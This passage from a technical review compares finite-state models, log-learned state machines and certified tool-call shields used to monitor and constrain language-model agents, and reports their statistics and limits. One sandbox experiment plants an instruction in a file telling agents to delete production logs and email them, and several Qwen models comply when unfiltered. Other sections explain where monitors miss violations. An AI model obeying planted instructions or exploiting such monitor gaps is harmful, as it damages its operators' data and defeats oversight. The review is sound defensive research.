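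N = ln(r/δ) / p

SWE-agent's machine has 51 transitions. With p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, N is ln(1,020) / 0.01, or about 693 runs. Cho and colleagues had 1,600 runs for training. They found that dependence between runs raises the requirement by about 11% on average. The bound also doesn't account for one-off transitions being deleted, and if every transition has to appear in at least two runs, the number rises to about 920.

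The assumed minimum frequency matters far more. If some transitions occur in one run in 10,000, the formula requires about 69,000 runs. Such a transition has a 15% chance of appearing in 1,600 runs, and if it appeared once, the algorithm would usually delete it. Leaving out rare transitions might help a monitor that raises an alarm on unknown ones, since a rare harmful step would trigger the alarm, but nobody can use the machine to prove that such a step is impossible.

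### Other ways to merge states

Cho and colleagues tested the method on 12 public datasets of agents that write code, browse the web, operate computers or serve customers. The machines had 7 to 43 states. Replay fitness, the share of a run's steps that the machine allows, averaged at least 0.997 on held-out runs in every dataset.

Other algorithms also start from recorded sequences but merge states by different rules. The table compares them on SWE-agent.

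| Algorithm | Rule for merging | States | Replay fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | same last activity | 25 | 0.999 |
| Alergia | statistically similar continuations | 35 | 0.999 |
| k-Tails, k = 1 | same possible next activity | 75 | 0.996 |
| k-Tails, k = 2 | same possible next two activities | 333 | 0.971 |
| RPNI | relies on negative examples | 59,510 | 0.646 |
| EDSM | relies on negative examples | 1 | 1.000 |

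Without negative examples, RPNI as implemented here merged almost no states and EDSM merged them all. Because RPNI needs those examples, Alergia is a fairer comparison, although Cho and colleagues emphasise that their machine is 2,380 times smaller than RPNI's. Alergia's machines had between one and six times as many states as theirs.

EDSM's single-state machine has perfect fitness only because it allows every sequence. A useful machine must also reject sequences the agent would not produce. The models built by two standard process-mining algorithms, the Heuristic Miner and the Inductive Miner, had fitness of at least 0.95 but precision between 0.10 and 0.80, so they allowed many orderings absent from the logs.

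Cho and colleagues' machines rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of shuffled runs, but these are easy tests. The machine for SWE-agent has 51 transitions, which cover only about 9% of the possible pairs of its 24 activities, so a random sequence of even ten steps has almost no chance of passing. Small changes are harder to detect. When Cho and colleagues deleted a single step from each telecom customer-service run, the machine still accepted 39% of the altered runs, so it could miss an agent that skips a required check.

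Alergia's extra states can preserve relevant history. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses Alergia to study an agent that tests computers for security weaknesses. A language model groups the agent's commands and their results into categories, and Alergia learns a Markov chain from 20 runs on each of 12 vulnerable machines. On one machine, the chain showed that after finding an exploitable permission, the agent used it immediately only 30% of the time. *ATLAS* uses the chains to explain agents and to advise weaker ones, but does not test the chains as monitors. With 20 runs, Alergia can distinguish two states only if what follows them differs greatly.

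Cho and colleagues found that keeping more history in the state machine did not improve failure prediction. With the same features and classifier, Alergia's machines had a lower AUROC than machines that keep less history on most datasets, including 0.714 against 0.805 on SWE-agent. They attribute this to Alergia's machines having fewer observations in each state.

### Predicting the next step

The machine predicts the next activity from how often each activity followed the current state in the logs, with Laplace smoothing. Because the state is the last activity, this amounts to a table of adjacent activity pairs, known in language processing as a bigram model. On all twelve datasets, the machine and a bigram model differed by no more than 0.0009 bits in cross-entropy, which measures how surprising the true next activity is on average, with one bit being the uncertainty of a fair coin flip.

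This simple table captures much of the regularity in the logs. Across five datasets, a predictor that uses only the frequency of each activity had an average cross-entropy of 2.44 bits, and the table reduced this to 0.93. A logistic regression that also used the last seven activities reached 0.73.

For SWE-agent, the uncertainty about the next activity is 1.06 bits given the last activity and 0.80 bits given the last two. The next activity therefore depends on more than the current state, which violates the Markov assumption. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) recommends checking for this before relying on a Markov chain learned from agent logs. Its test compares a chain based on the last activity with one based on the last two, and penalises the second for its extra parameters. A small recurrent network, which can use earlier steps, predicted SWE-agent's next activity correctly 85% of the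 time, compared with 66% for the transition table.

Cho and colleagues also put the machine's predictions into the prompt of GPT-4.1-mini and asked it for the next activity. On all eight datasets, this beat Agent Workflow Memory, which supplies typical sequences from successful runs, by 0.8 to 25.3 percentage points. The largest gain was on SWE-smith, a set of synthetic coding runs, where they report 100% accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with their own estimate that 0.55 bits of uncertainty remain on that dataset even when the last three activities are known.

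### One machine for four language models

Three of the datasets come from tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark on which GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the same tasks. Cho and colleagues built one state machine for each of the benchmark's three domains from runs by all four models, and each machine replayed every model's held-out runs with a fitness of 1.000. They conclude that the structure of an agent's behaviour depends more on the harness (the software that supplies the tools and prompts) than on the language model.

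The perfect score is weak evidence that the models share most of their transitions, because the pooled machine already contains nearly every transition that each model made in training. A stricter test is to build the machine from one model's runs and replay another's on it. Average fitness was 0.962 for airline customers, 0.972 for retail and 0.990 for telecom. These figures are still high, so the models do share most of their transitions.

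State machines learned from different language models' logs share transitions partly because the harness imposes many of them. A tool's result has to follow each tool call, and the customer replies after the agent writes to them. Learning a machine from logs partly recovers these rules, which an engineer could read in the harness's code. But because of the shared structure, a company could change its language model and keep much of its monitor.

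Signs of failure transferred less well between models. A classifier trained and tested on the same model's runs had an average AUROC of 0.877, which fell to 0.786 when the test runs came from a different model. It was as low as 0.54 for some pairs of models. So the harness largely determines which steps are possible, but how a run fails depends more on the model. The evidence comes from a single benchmark, and all four models date from 2025.

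### Which features predict failure

Replay fitness has an AUROC of about 0.5 for predicting failure. Failed runs were part of the training data and consist mostly of the same adjacent pairs as successful ones, so both kinds of run score close to 1. They differ in how often they take each transition and in what happens at each step.

Cho and colleagues therefore computed features for each state, including how often the run visits it, how long the messages are and how many errors occur there. They added five measures of how surprising the run's transitions are, and trained a classifier on runs with known outcomes. The table gives the classifier's AUROC on held-out runs.

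| Dataset | Task | Runs | States | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench telecom | customer service | 1,824 | 43 | 0.941 |
| WebArena | web browsing | 8,337 | 25 | 0.903 |
| ATBench | mixed, labelled safe or unsafe | 1,000 | 15 | 0.894 |
| AgentNet | desktop computer use | 5,000 | 25 | 0.890 |
| tau2-bench airline | customer service | 800 | 18 | 0.864 |
| SWE-agent | coding | 2,000 | 25 | 0.799 |
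| tau2-bench retail | customer service | 1,824 | 19 | 0.779 |
| OSWorld | desktop computer use | 2,166 | 27 | 0.774 |
| SWE-smith | coding, synthetic | 500 | 10 | 0.703 |

The other three datasets had no usable outcome labels. In one of them, the last activity was "complete" or "incomplete", which reveals the outcome.

For SWE-agent, the strongest sign of success was reaching the submit state. Long edit messages and errors during editing were signs of failure. These results use complete runs, and whether an agent submits its work is known only at the end. A classifier limited to the first half of each run had an AUROC of 0.726, compared with 0.773 for complete runs in the same test.

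Most of this information does not come from the state machine. Each state is an activity, so "average message length in the edit state" is the average length of edit messages, which can be computed without a state machine. On SWE-agent, the same type of classifier reached 0.793 with features of the activity sequence alone and 0.813 with the per-state features. The per-state features also include message lengths and error rates, which may account for the small difference.

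The transition probabilities alone did much worse. Cho and colleagues prove that, if each activity depends only on the current state and there is enough data, the best test compares how likely a run is under a chain learned from successes with how likely it is under one learned from failures. On SWE-agent, this test reached only 0.626, while a few simple statistics, such as run length and the number of distinct activities, reached 0.782. The runs evidently contain information that the chains leave out.

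ATBench is the only dataset whose labels concern safety. The labels in the others record whether the agent completed its task, and an agent can fail to fix a bug without doing any harm. The AUROC of 0.894 on ATBench is therefore the most relevant result for a safety monitor, but it is unclear what produced it. Activity counts with a simpler classifier reached only 0.553, so the order of activities, the content of the messages or the stronger classifier must explain most of the result. Cho and colleagues list feature weights only for the two coding datasets.

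### The online monitor

Cho and colleagues' runtime monitor is much simpler than the classifier. It tracks the agent's state in the machine and raises an alarm if the agent stays in one state for five steps, or if it returns to earlier states too often after visiting a minimum number of distinct states. They simulated the monitor on recorded runs and reported its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of failures that set off an alarm).

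| Dataset | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged | F1 of the monitor | F1 of flagging every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 95.5% | 84% | 0.904 | 0.914 |
| tau2-bench airline | 79.2% | 37% | 0.776 | 0.75 |
| tau2-bench retail | 60% | 65% | 0.409 | 0.49 |
| SWE-smith | 100% | 100% | 0.276 | 0.28 |

On SWE-agent, 84.3% of the runs fail, so flagging every run would catch every failure and give an F1 of 0.914. The monitor's F1 was slightly lower, at 0.904. The published precision and recall imply that it would also stop about 84% of the successful runs. On average, it raised its alarm 32% of the way through a run. This would save a lot of computation, but mostly by stopping nearly every run.

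Cho and colleagues acknowledge the problem with F1 and also report AUROC, which does not depend on the failure rate. The AUROC was 0.66 with features from the first quarter of each SWE-agent run. The machine therefore gives some early warning, but not enough to stop runs automatically at this threshold.

A stricter threshold works better for that purpose. At the strictest setting, every alarm on SWE-agent was correct, but the monitor caught only 11.3% of failures and raised its alarms 59% of the way through a run on average. It raised roughly 38 alarms, too few to show that false alarms would be rare in use. The rule also needs adjusting for each kind of agent. On WebArena, successful runs loop more than failed ones, so a monitor that treats loops as a warning sign would tend to stop successful runs.

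### Comparison with ProbGuard

Cho and colleagues also compared their classifier with their own implementation of ProbGuard on five datasets. No expert had written predicates for these datasets, so they used the last activity as the abstract state. The datasets also had no defined unsafe state, so they chose the one, three, five or ten activities most strongly associated with failure and computed the chance of reaching any of them within 3 to 50 steps. The table gives the best of the 20 resulting settings.

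| Dataset | ProbGuard without predicates | Cho and colleagues' classifier |
|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench telecom | 0.709 | 0.941 |
| tau2-bench airline | 0.723 | 0.864 |
| tau2-bench retail | 0.566 | 0.779 |
| SWE-agent | 0.683 | 0.799 |
| SWE-smith | 0.525 | 0.703 |
| Average | 0.641 | 0.817 |

A likely reason ProbGuard did worse is that it reduces each run to a single probability, while Cho and colleagues' classifier uses message lengths, error rates and many other features. Cho and colleagues suggest it was partly because each of ProbGuard's states had too few visits, but that can't be the explanation, because their own machine also has one state per activity and learns from the same runs.

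The comparison also leaves out what makes ProbGuard useful, namely its expert-written predicates and an unsafe state that is an actual violation. An agent can fail a task without performing any activity that is bad in itself. The results show that the chance of reaching a suspicious activity predicts task failure poorly, but they do not show which method would prevent more harm.

Cho and colleagues propose combining the two approaches by checking their state machine against the kind of safety property ProbGuard uses. For most properties, an expert would again have to add predicates, because the state Edit is the same whether the agent has corrected a spelling mistake or deleted a password check. A run can also do harm while following a normal order of activities.

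## Certified filters that abstract the agent's environment

ProbGuard's Markov chain and the state machines learned from logs both describe an agent and its surroundings together. If a company replaces the language model, the recorded behaviour may no longer apply. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) avoids this problem by modelling only what tool calls do. Its filter sits between the language model and its tools, and blocks enough calls to keep the chance of irreversible harm below a chosen limit, whichever model proposes them.

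A shield is such a filter. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield from a safety rule and a coarse finite model of the environment. One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank. While the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second and at most 1 litre flows out, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time. An algorithm treats the rule and the model as a game with 602 states, in which the environment may make any move the model allows. It finds the states from which the learner can always avoid a violation, and the shield permits only actions guaranteed to lead to one of those states. For example, the shield won't let the learner open the valve above 93 litres,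 because three seconds of full inflow could fill the tank. The shield blocks actions only when necessary, but someone must first supply a correct model of the environment.

### Four assumptions

Baheri and Wei, like Wang and Sun, define the abstract states with predicates, such as "the agent has write permission" or "an irreversible call has run". The actions are types of tool call, plus HALT, which ends the run and hands control to a person. The shield lists the permitted actions for each abstract state, and HALT is always among them. The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

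1. The predicates are Markov: given the abstract state and the action, the rest of the transcript says nothing more about the next abstract state.
2. Harm is irreversible: a run that enters an unsafe state stays there.
3. Stopping is safe: from every other state, HALT ends the run without harm.
4. Effects do not depend on who acts: a call has the same outcome probabilities whichever language model makes it.

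An engineer can easily arrange irreversibility by adding a predicate that records the harm and never resets. Safe stopping excludes some real tasks, such as maintenance that takes a service offline and must later restore it. The assumption about who acts suits a file system, which carries out a delete command the same way for every caller, but not a human colleague who learns to distrust a careless agent. This assumption also requires the action or the predicates to record every argument that matters, since deleting a temporary file and deleting a customer database are both calls to "delete".

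The Markov assumption is the most demanding. Under the formal definition in *Markov Abstractions for PAC Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Decision Processes* (2022), two histories may share an abstract state only if every action has the same outcome probabilities after both. Suppose deleting a folder is harmless when a backup exists, and no predicate records backups. If the logs come from a careful agent that always makes a backup, deletion looks harmless, but a careless agent in the same abstract state will lose the data. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes more generally that without the Markov property, the mixture of real situations behind an abstract state can depend on the agent's policy. A missing predicate can therefore break the fourth assumption as well as the first, and the certificate would then not carry over to a new model.

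### The confidence radius

Baheri and Wei estimate the outcome probabilities for each state-action pair from the logged frequencies and surround each estimate with every distribution that the data cannot rule out. These are the distributions whose differences from the estimate, summed over all outcomes without regard to sign, are at most

β = √( (2/n) × ln( (2^k − 2) × R / δ ) )

Here n is the number of observations used for the state-action pair, k the number of possible outcomes, R the number of pairs with uncertain outcomes, and δ the permitted probability that any of the R sets fails to contain the true distribution. The formula extends Hoeffding's inequality from a single probability to a whole distribution. The factor 2^k − 2 counts the groups of outcomes whose estimated total probability could be wrong.

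With two outcomes, 24 pairs, 4,000 observations and δ = 0.05, (2 × 24) / 0.05 = 960, whose natural logarithm is 6.87, so β = √(0.0005 × 6.87) ≈ 0.059. Probability added to one outcome must come from the other, so at most half of β, or 0.029, can move to the worse outcome. If a call did harm in 1% of its logged uses, the calculation uses a harm probability of 3.9%.

The margin accumulates over a task. Over ten calls, a risk of 1% per call gives a total of 9.6%, and a risk of 3.9% gives 33%. Even if the call never did harm in 4,000 uses, the certified risk over ten calls would be 26%, provided harm is listed as a possible outcome. Bringing that below 5% would take about 131,000 harmless observations. The formula is this loose because it gives rare outcomes the same margin as common ones. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) also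 builds shields from uncertain probabilities. According to Baheri and Wei, it uses Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are exact for a single probability. For 4,000 independent harmless uses, such an interval would put the risk below 0.2% per call, or 2% over ten.

Ordinary logs are also difficult to average, because an agent may stop using a tool as soon as it fails, so the number of recorded uses depends on the outcomes that the engineer wants to average. *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Starre, Loog and Oliehoek, 2022) shows that abstraction can also make samples depend on each other, because one abstract state covers several real ones. The paper accounts for this dependence with bounds for martingale differences, which are sequences of errors that each have an expected value of zero given everything that came before.

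Baheri and Wei use a bound of the same kind and fix n for each pair before anyone examines the logs. They use the first n outcomes and discard the rest. If a pair has fewer than n outcomes, its set contains every distribution over the possible outcomes, so the calculation must assume that the worst outcome is certain. An engineer who has already looked at the counts can't choose n this way and needs separate logs or a different statistical bound.

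### The worst-case recursion

Limiting the risk of each action separately can still leave the total risk too high. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that acts four times, each time choosing between a harmless action and one with a 10% chance of harm. The total risk must not exceed 10%. A common kind of probabilistic shield permits an action if the agent could stay within the limit by acting as safely as possible afterwards. This shield would permit the risky action all four times, for a total risk of 34%.

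Baheri and Wei assume instead that the agent will always take the most dangerous permitted action. Write V(k, s) for the worst-case risk in abstract state s with k calls left. V is 1 in every unsafe state and 0 after HALT. With no calls left, it is 0 in all the other states too. Otherwise,

V(k, s) = max over permitted a of max over q in C(s, a) of Σ over s′ of q(s′) × V(k − 1, s′)

where C(s, a) is the set of distributions that the data allow for action a in state s. The inner maximum is easy to compute: sort the outcomes by risk and move up to β/2 of the probability from the safest to the most dangerous. If a task allows T calls and starts in state s₀, then V(T, s₀) is the certificate. The shield is acceptable if this number does not exceed the budget, ε.

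This bound holds for every controller, meaning any language model or program that chooses the calls. The proof first shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the logs, every set C(s, a) contains the true distribution. It then assumes that every set does and works backwards from the end of the task.

With no calls left, the run is either unsafe or not, and V is correct. Suppose that V(k − 1, s′) bounds the risk in every state s′ with k − 1 calls left, after any transcript. With k calls left, the controller reads the transcript and chooses a permitted action. By the first and fourth assumptions, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and the action, so the action's risk is at most the true average of V(k − 1, s′). This average can't exceed the inner maximum, because the true distribution belongs to C(s, a), and the inner maximum can't exceed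 the maximum over all permitted actions. If the controller chooses at random, its risk is an average of numbers that don't exceed that maximum. The bound therefore holds with k calls left and, by induction, for the whole task.

The transcript affects only which action the model chooses, and the proof allows for every choice, so it holds even if the model is confused, hijacked or trying to cause harm. It also holds if the model changes its plans after a refusal, because a blocked call changes no predicate and does not count towards T.

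### Choosing what to forbid

A shield that permits only HALT has a certified risk of zero, but it stops the agent from doing anything useful. Baheri and Wei instead start with every action permitted and forbid one action in one state at a time until the certified risk is within the budget. They prefer to forbid actions whose removal greatly reduces the risk and which a competent agent would rarely need, and they try to keep the goal reachable. This takes a few seconds on their examples. They can use the same logs to choose the shield and to certify it, because the statistical part of the proof doesn't depend on the shield.

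The result need not be the least restrictive filter, and under a limit on risk, a least restrictive filter may not exist. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can both guarantee such a limit and leave every safe policy unchanged. Suppose an agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability, each room contains an action that is certain to do harm, and the permitted risk is 50%. An agent that would take the harmful action only in the left room is within the limit, and so is one that would take it only in the right room. A shield that permits both actions also permits an agent that would take the harmful action in either room, which raises the risk to 100%. The shield sees only the room the agent entered, so it has to interfere with at least one of the two acceptable agents.

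Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this problem by having the agent divide its remaining risk budget among the possible next states before one of them occurs. Their shield then allows every safe policy for the uncertain model. A language-model agent would have to supply these budgets with every call, whereas Baheri and Wei's filter needs only the name of the call.

### A grid with known risks

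The grid experiment compares the certificate with exact answers. An agent crosses a seven-by-seven grid from one corner to the opposite corner, and the nine cells in the middle are unsafe. Each move slips with probability 0.16, and the agent has 16 steps. Without a shield, the worst controller reaches the unsafe block almost every time.

Baheri and Wei built a shield from 12,000 logged episodes with a risk budget of 0.10. The certified risk was 0.072, and the exact worst-case risk was 0.009. In 40,000 episodes, an adversary that knew the worst permitted policy reached the unsafe block 1% of the time, while a competent controller and a random one each reached it 0.0% of the time.

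The guarantee concerns the randomness in which logs are collected, so the researchers repeated the construction on 100 independent datasets at each of two sizes.

| Logged episodes | Datasets with true risk within the certificate | Average certificate | Average true worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 100 of 100 | 0.076 | 0.002 |
| 12,000 | 100 of 100 | 0.074 | 0.008 |

The true risk also stayed within the budget in all 100 trials at each size, so the failure rate at each size is below 3% with 95% confidence, consistent with the guaranteed 5%. The true risk rises with more data because the sets shrink and the shield can permit more.

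The certificate was about nine times the true risk with 12,000 episodes and nearly 40 times with 2,500. This caution restricts the agent. The shield built from the 12,000 episodes forbade 50.5% of the state-action pairs, but would have forbidden only 25.5% if the method could have used the observations it discarded. For a fixed shield, more logs lowered the certificate slowly, from 0.189 with 3,000 episodes to 0.023 with 120,000.

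### A hazard that the logs never contain

The other test environment, a simulated file system, is closer to what a real agent works in. The agent can read, change permissions, write, delete, send or halt. Four predicates record whether it is in the protected directory, has write permission, has confirmation for the change, and has already issued a destructive call. Its task is to obtain confirmation and then write to the production directory, within ten calls. The agent can cause harm by gaining write access to production before confirmation and then writing or deleting there, or by deleting files elsewhere and then sending.

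Baheri and Wei recorded 4,000 episodes of a scripted agent that never takes either harmful route. From these logs they built five filters with a risk budget of 0.05 and tested each against an adversary. The table gives averages over 200 repetitions.

| Filter | Certified risk | Risk with an adversary | State-action pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in: treats the logged frequencies as exact | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
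| Policy-specific: certifies only the scripted agent | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Count threshold: forbids pairs seen fewer than ten times | none | 0.00 | 80.2% |
| Bayesian: adds a prior to the counts | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.3% |
| Robust: the filter described here | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.2% |

The plug-in filter assigns zero probability to a hazard that never occurred, so it certifies perfect safety and the adversary does harm every time. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also found that shields built on point estimates can violate their safety limit. The robust filter assumes the worst of the outcomes the engineer listed for an unobserved action. It can therefore permit a rare action with no harmful outcome, which the count threshold can't. The robust filter forbade four of the 96 state-action pairs.

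The scripted agent succeeded in 99% of episodes behind every filter, even the one that forbade 80% of the pairs, because it never needed the forbidden pairs. Its success rate therefore doesn't show how much a filter would hamper an agent that works differently.

The certificate of 0.00 suggests that the statistics mattered little here. If a permitted call could lead directly to harm, the confidence radius would add a few per cent of risk for that call alone, so the robust filter probably left no route to harm, whatever the probabilities. A classical shield like the one for the water tank could then have reached the same result from the list of possible outcomes, without logs. If so, the sandbox tests the engineer's knowledge of the tools, and only the grid tests the estimation of risk.

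### Seven controllers behind one filter

Baheri and Wei then tested the same kind of filter on language models, again building it from the scripted agent's logs. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each at temperatures 0 and 1. Including the scripted agent, this made seven controllers, and each ran 150 episodes. In 39 of each controller's episodes, the first file the agent read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. When the filter blocked a call, the model could try again, but four blocked calls in a row ended the episode.

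| Controller | Unsafe, no filter | Unsafe, filter | Success, no filter | Success, filter | Blocked calls per 100 executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0 |
| 1.5B, temperature 0 | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 42.0 |
| 3B, temperature 0 | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% | 43.4 |
| 7B, temperature 0 | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% | 6.5 |
| 7B, temperature 1 | 21.3% | 0% | 59.3% | 59.3% | 6.1 |

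The other two controllers were the smaller models at temperature 1, and one of them had the highest unsafe rate without the filter, 84.7%. With the filter, none of the seven controllers caused any harm across all 1,050 episodes. This gives 95% confidence bounds on the filtered unsafe rate of 2% for each controller and 0.29% for the average over all seven.

At temperature 0, the 7B model caused harm only when attacked, in 31 of its 39 attacked episodes. The filter stopped these attacks by blocking 39 delete calls, without changing the success rate. The filter also helped the 3B model, which tended to change permissions before it had confirmation. When the filter blocked the change, the model often got confirmation and then finished the task. The 1.5B model at temperature 0 began every episode with the same forbidden call and never completed the task, with or without the filter.

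A refusal alone gives the agent no guidance on what to do instead. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that adds advice to its refusals, for example that the agent has to check the distance before it books a flight. The shield also stops the agent from finishing while a required step is missing. In the paper's experiments, agents without this guidance could keep proposing blocked calls and never complete the task. Such advice might have helped the 1.5B model.

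The zero in 1,050 episodes is not very surprising, because the simulator evaluates every predicate correctly and each model replies with only the name of a tool, so it cannot hide anything in arguments. Under these conditions the theorem applies to any controller, and the runs mainly confirm that the software works. They provide little evidence about whether the assumptions would hold around a more capable agent. The Qwen2.5 models date from 2024 and are far weaker than the agents that companies now deploy. A stronger agent with a command line could find ways to cause harm that no predicate covers.

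### What the engineer has to know

The guarantee holds only if the list of possible outcomes for each call in each abstract state is complete. Extra outcomes never invalidate it, but they can make the filter useless. If an engineer can't rule out that an ordinary "read" does harm, the calculation above gives a certified risk of 26% over ten calls even after 4,000 harmless reads, and a budget of 5% would rule out reading. The method therefore works best where most calls clearly cannot do harm directly, as in a permission system, and poorly where any call might.

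An expert also has to choose the predicates. Anand and colleagues automate a similar step for written company rules. One language model translates a manual into logic, another writes example runs and labels them as compliant or not, and a program compares the translation with the labels until they agree. They acknowledge that agreement does not prove the translation complete. A short list of predicates can also easily miss violations. In their travel example, a single predicate "distance checked" would let an agent check the route from Toronto to Chicago and then book a flight to Montreal, so their system tracks every route separately.

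Some predicates have no exact test, such as whether an email contains personal data. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) had a small language model judge another agent's calls while that agent was under attack. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4 in 949 episodes, but the judge blocked 78% of calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the sandbox results because they come from a different benchmark, but they suggest what a filter loses without exact predicates.

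Ray also reran the same 389 tasks with and without this judge. Five attacks succeeded only when the judge was present, because a refusal, like ProbGuard's warnings, changes what the agent does next. Baheri and Wei's certificate avoids this problem by bounding the risk of every possible reaction, provided the predicates are correct.

Both test environments are tiny. According to Könighofer and colleagues, modern methods can compute shields for environments with billions of states, so data may be a tighter limit than computation. With 20 predicates and 20 types of call, there are up to 21 million state-action pairs, and observing each one 4,000 times would require 84 billion logged calls. An agent would visit only a fraction of these pairs, but the filter would probably have to block any call for which it lacked data and harm was possible.

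### Testing the Markov assumption

Baheri and Wei check logs for signs that a set of predicates is too coarse by testing whether earlier states still matter. For each state-action pair with enough data, they compare the outcome frequencies after different previous states. They correct for the number of pairs tested and also report the largest difference, measured in the same way as β. To see how large a difference chance alone would produce, they shuffle the previous states and repeat the measurement. The last column gives the value that 95% of the shuffles stay below.

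| Environment | Pairs tested | Pairs that fail | Largest difference | Largest difference by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 160 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| File system | 15 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| File system without the confirmation predicate | 7 | 4 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

The test detected the missing predicate, and a failure like this shows that the abstraction is wrong. A pass is much weaker evidence that the abstraction is right, because the test can't examine pairs that the logs seldom contain, and these include the hazards. The test also looks back only one step, so it can miss the effects of earlier events. Looking further back soon leaves too few observations of each pair. When Baheri and Wei added the previous action to the comparison, no pair in the grid had enough observations, and the number of failures in the damaged file system fell from four to two.

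In *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020) propose adding past steps to the state, one at a time, until their test no longer rejects the Markov assumption. This works when the outcome depends on a fixed number of recent steps. If the outcome depends on a hidden fact, such as a backup that someone else may have made, no number of past steps is enough. An engineer who adds predicates after a failed test also needs fresh logs for the certificate, because the certificate's proof assumes that the predicates were chosen independently of the data.

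Baheri and Wei also calculate how much the bound rises if outcomes depend slightly on history. Suppose that, for any state and action, the outcome distributions after two different histories differ by at most η. Adding η to every radius makes the certificate valid again. In the worst case, a further η/2 of the probability can then shift at each step. Since no state has a risk above 1, the bound rises by at most η/2 per step, or Tη/2 over the task.

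This adds a lot to the bound unless η is very small. With ten calls, an η of 0.01 could add 0.05, which is the sandbox's whole budget. The largest difference measured there, 0.08, could add as much as 0.40, and the 0.14 measured on the grid would add more than 1 over 16 steps, which makes the bound meaningless. Chance alone could produce both differences, so the true η may be zero, but these logs are too small to establish that it is below 0.01. The true η could also exceed the measured values, because they compare only one kind of history.

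The penalty disappears if none of the listed outcomes of the permitted actions can lead to harm. Widening the sets changes the probabilities of those outcomes but adds no new ones, so the certified risk stays at zero. This is probably the case in the file system, where the guarantee would hold even if the Markov assumption failed, as long as the predicates are accurate and the list of outcomes is complete for every history. On the grid, every route to the goal carries some risk, and the certificate requires the probabilities to be the same for every history.

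## What the cases share and where they differ

The certified filter for the simulated file system has only 16 abstract states because it tracks four yes-or-no predicates. The table compares it with the other six kinds of finite model.

| Finite model | What it abstracts | States | What the guarantee covers | Main assumption | Largest system tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automata learned by queries | a network's answers to chosen strings | up to about 5,000 | agreement on the strings tried | those strings are typical of real use | GPT-2, limited to digits or numeric tokens |
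| Boxes | activations at one or a few layers | a few boxes per class | no alarm on the inputs used to build the boxes | bad inputs produce unusual activations | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
| Markov chains over activations | paths through the activations | 32 in ReGA, up to ten billion in LUNA | nothing | harmful text follows different paths | a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model |
| Trees of likely text | continuations of one prompt | 185 to 255,085 in LLMCHECKER's examples | bounds on the chance of a bad text for that prompt and length | the check on each text is correct | Llama-3.3-70B |
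| Chains learned from an agent's runs | predicates about the agent's situation | up to 16 in the timing tests | the estimated risk, given far more runs than the tests used | the predicates contain all the history that matters | an agent on GPT-4o-mini, and the Apollo driving system |
| State machines built from logs | the agent's last activity | 7 to 43 | with enough runs, the log contains every transition above a chosen frequency | future runs resemble logged ones | agents on GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among others |
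| Certified filters | the effects of tool calls | 16 in the file system | the risk of irreversible harm over a whole task, whichever model chooses the calls | accurate Markov predicates and complete lists of outcomes | Qwen2.5-7B in a simulated file system |

### Narrow questions make small models

The number of states depends far more on what the monitor has to distinguish than on the size of the network. ReGA, which tracks only harm, used 32 states, while some of LUNA's general chains had billions. The machines built from logs have fewer than 50 states because an agent takes only a few dozen kinds of step, whichever language model chooses them. Text trees give every text its own state, so they are manageable only because they cover one prompt and a few tokens.

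A small model is useful only if the distinctions it drops don't matter to the rule. The single-state machine that one algorithm built from a coding agent's logs could detect nothing. A missing predicate, such as one for backups, is harder to notice because the model still looks complete.

In 2023, Huang and colleagues recommended that research on verifying language models focus on black-box methods, which use only inputs and outputs. The table partly supports this advice. A company can monitor tool calls even if it rents its language model and can't see the activations. Boxes and activation chains need the activations, and text trees need the probability of each next token.

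### The strongest guarantee describes the environment

The certified filter's guarantee is the only one in the table that limits the chance of harm over a whole task. This is possible because tools are easier to describe than language models. An engineer can list the possible effects of a delete command, but no one can do the same for a language model's output.

Ctrl-G's guarantee similarly holds however badly the hidden Markov model imitates the network. So the two most reliable runtime guarantees for language models both come from software that enforces an exact rule. Neither requires an accurate finite model of the network, although most of the other cases began with the idea of using one.

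These guarantees are also narrow. A filter on tool calls won't detect that a model is giving a user dangerous medical advice. In their review, Dantas and colleagues found no approach that was at once sound, complete and scalable, captured the intended meaning of the rules, and left the agent useful. They gave seven of their nine main conclusions the lowest grade of certainty because each rests on only one or two studies in narrow domains.

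### Who decides what counts as harm

None of these finite models includes a definition of harm unless someone supplies one. Box-based monitors use unfamiliarity as a substitute for harm. An automaton learned by queries describes what a network does, but an engineer has to specify which strings are forbidden.

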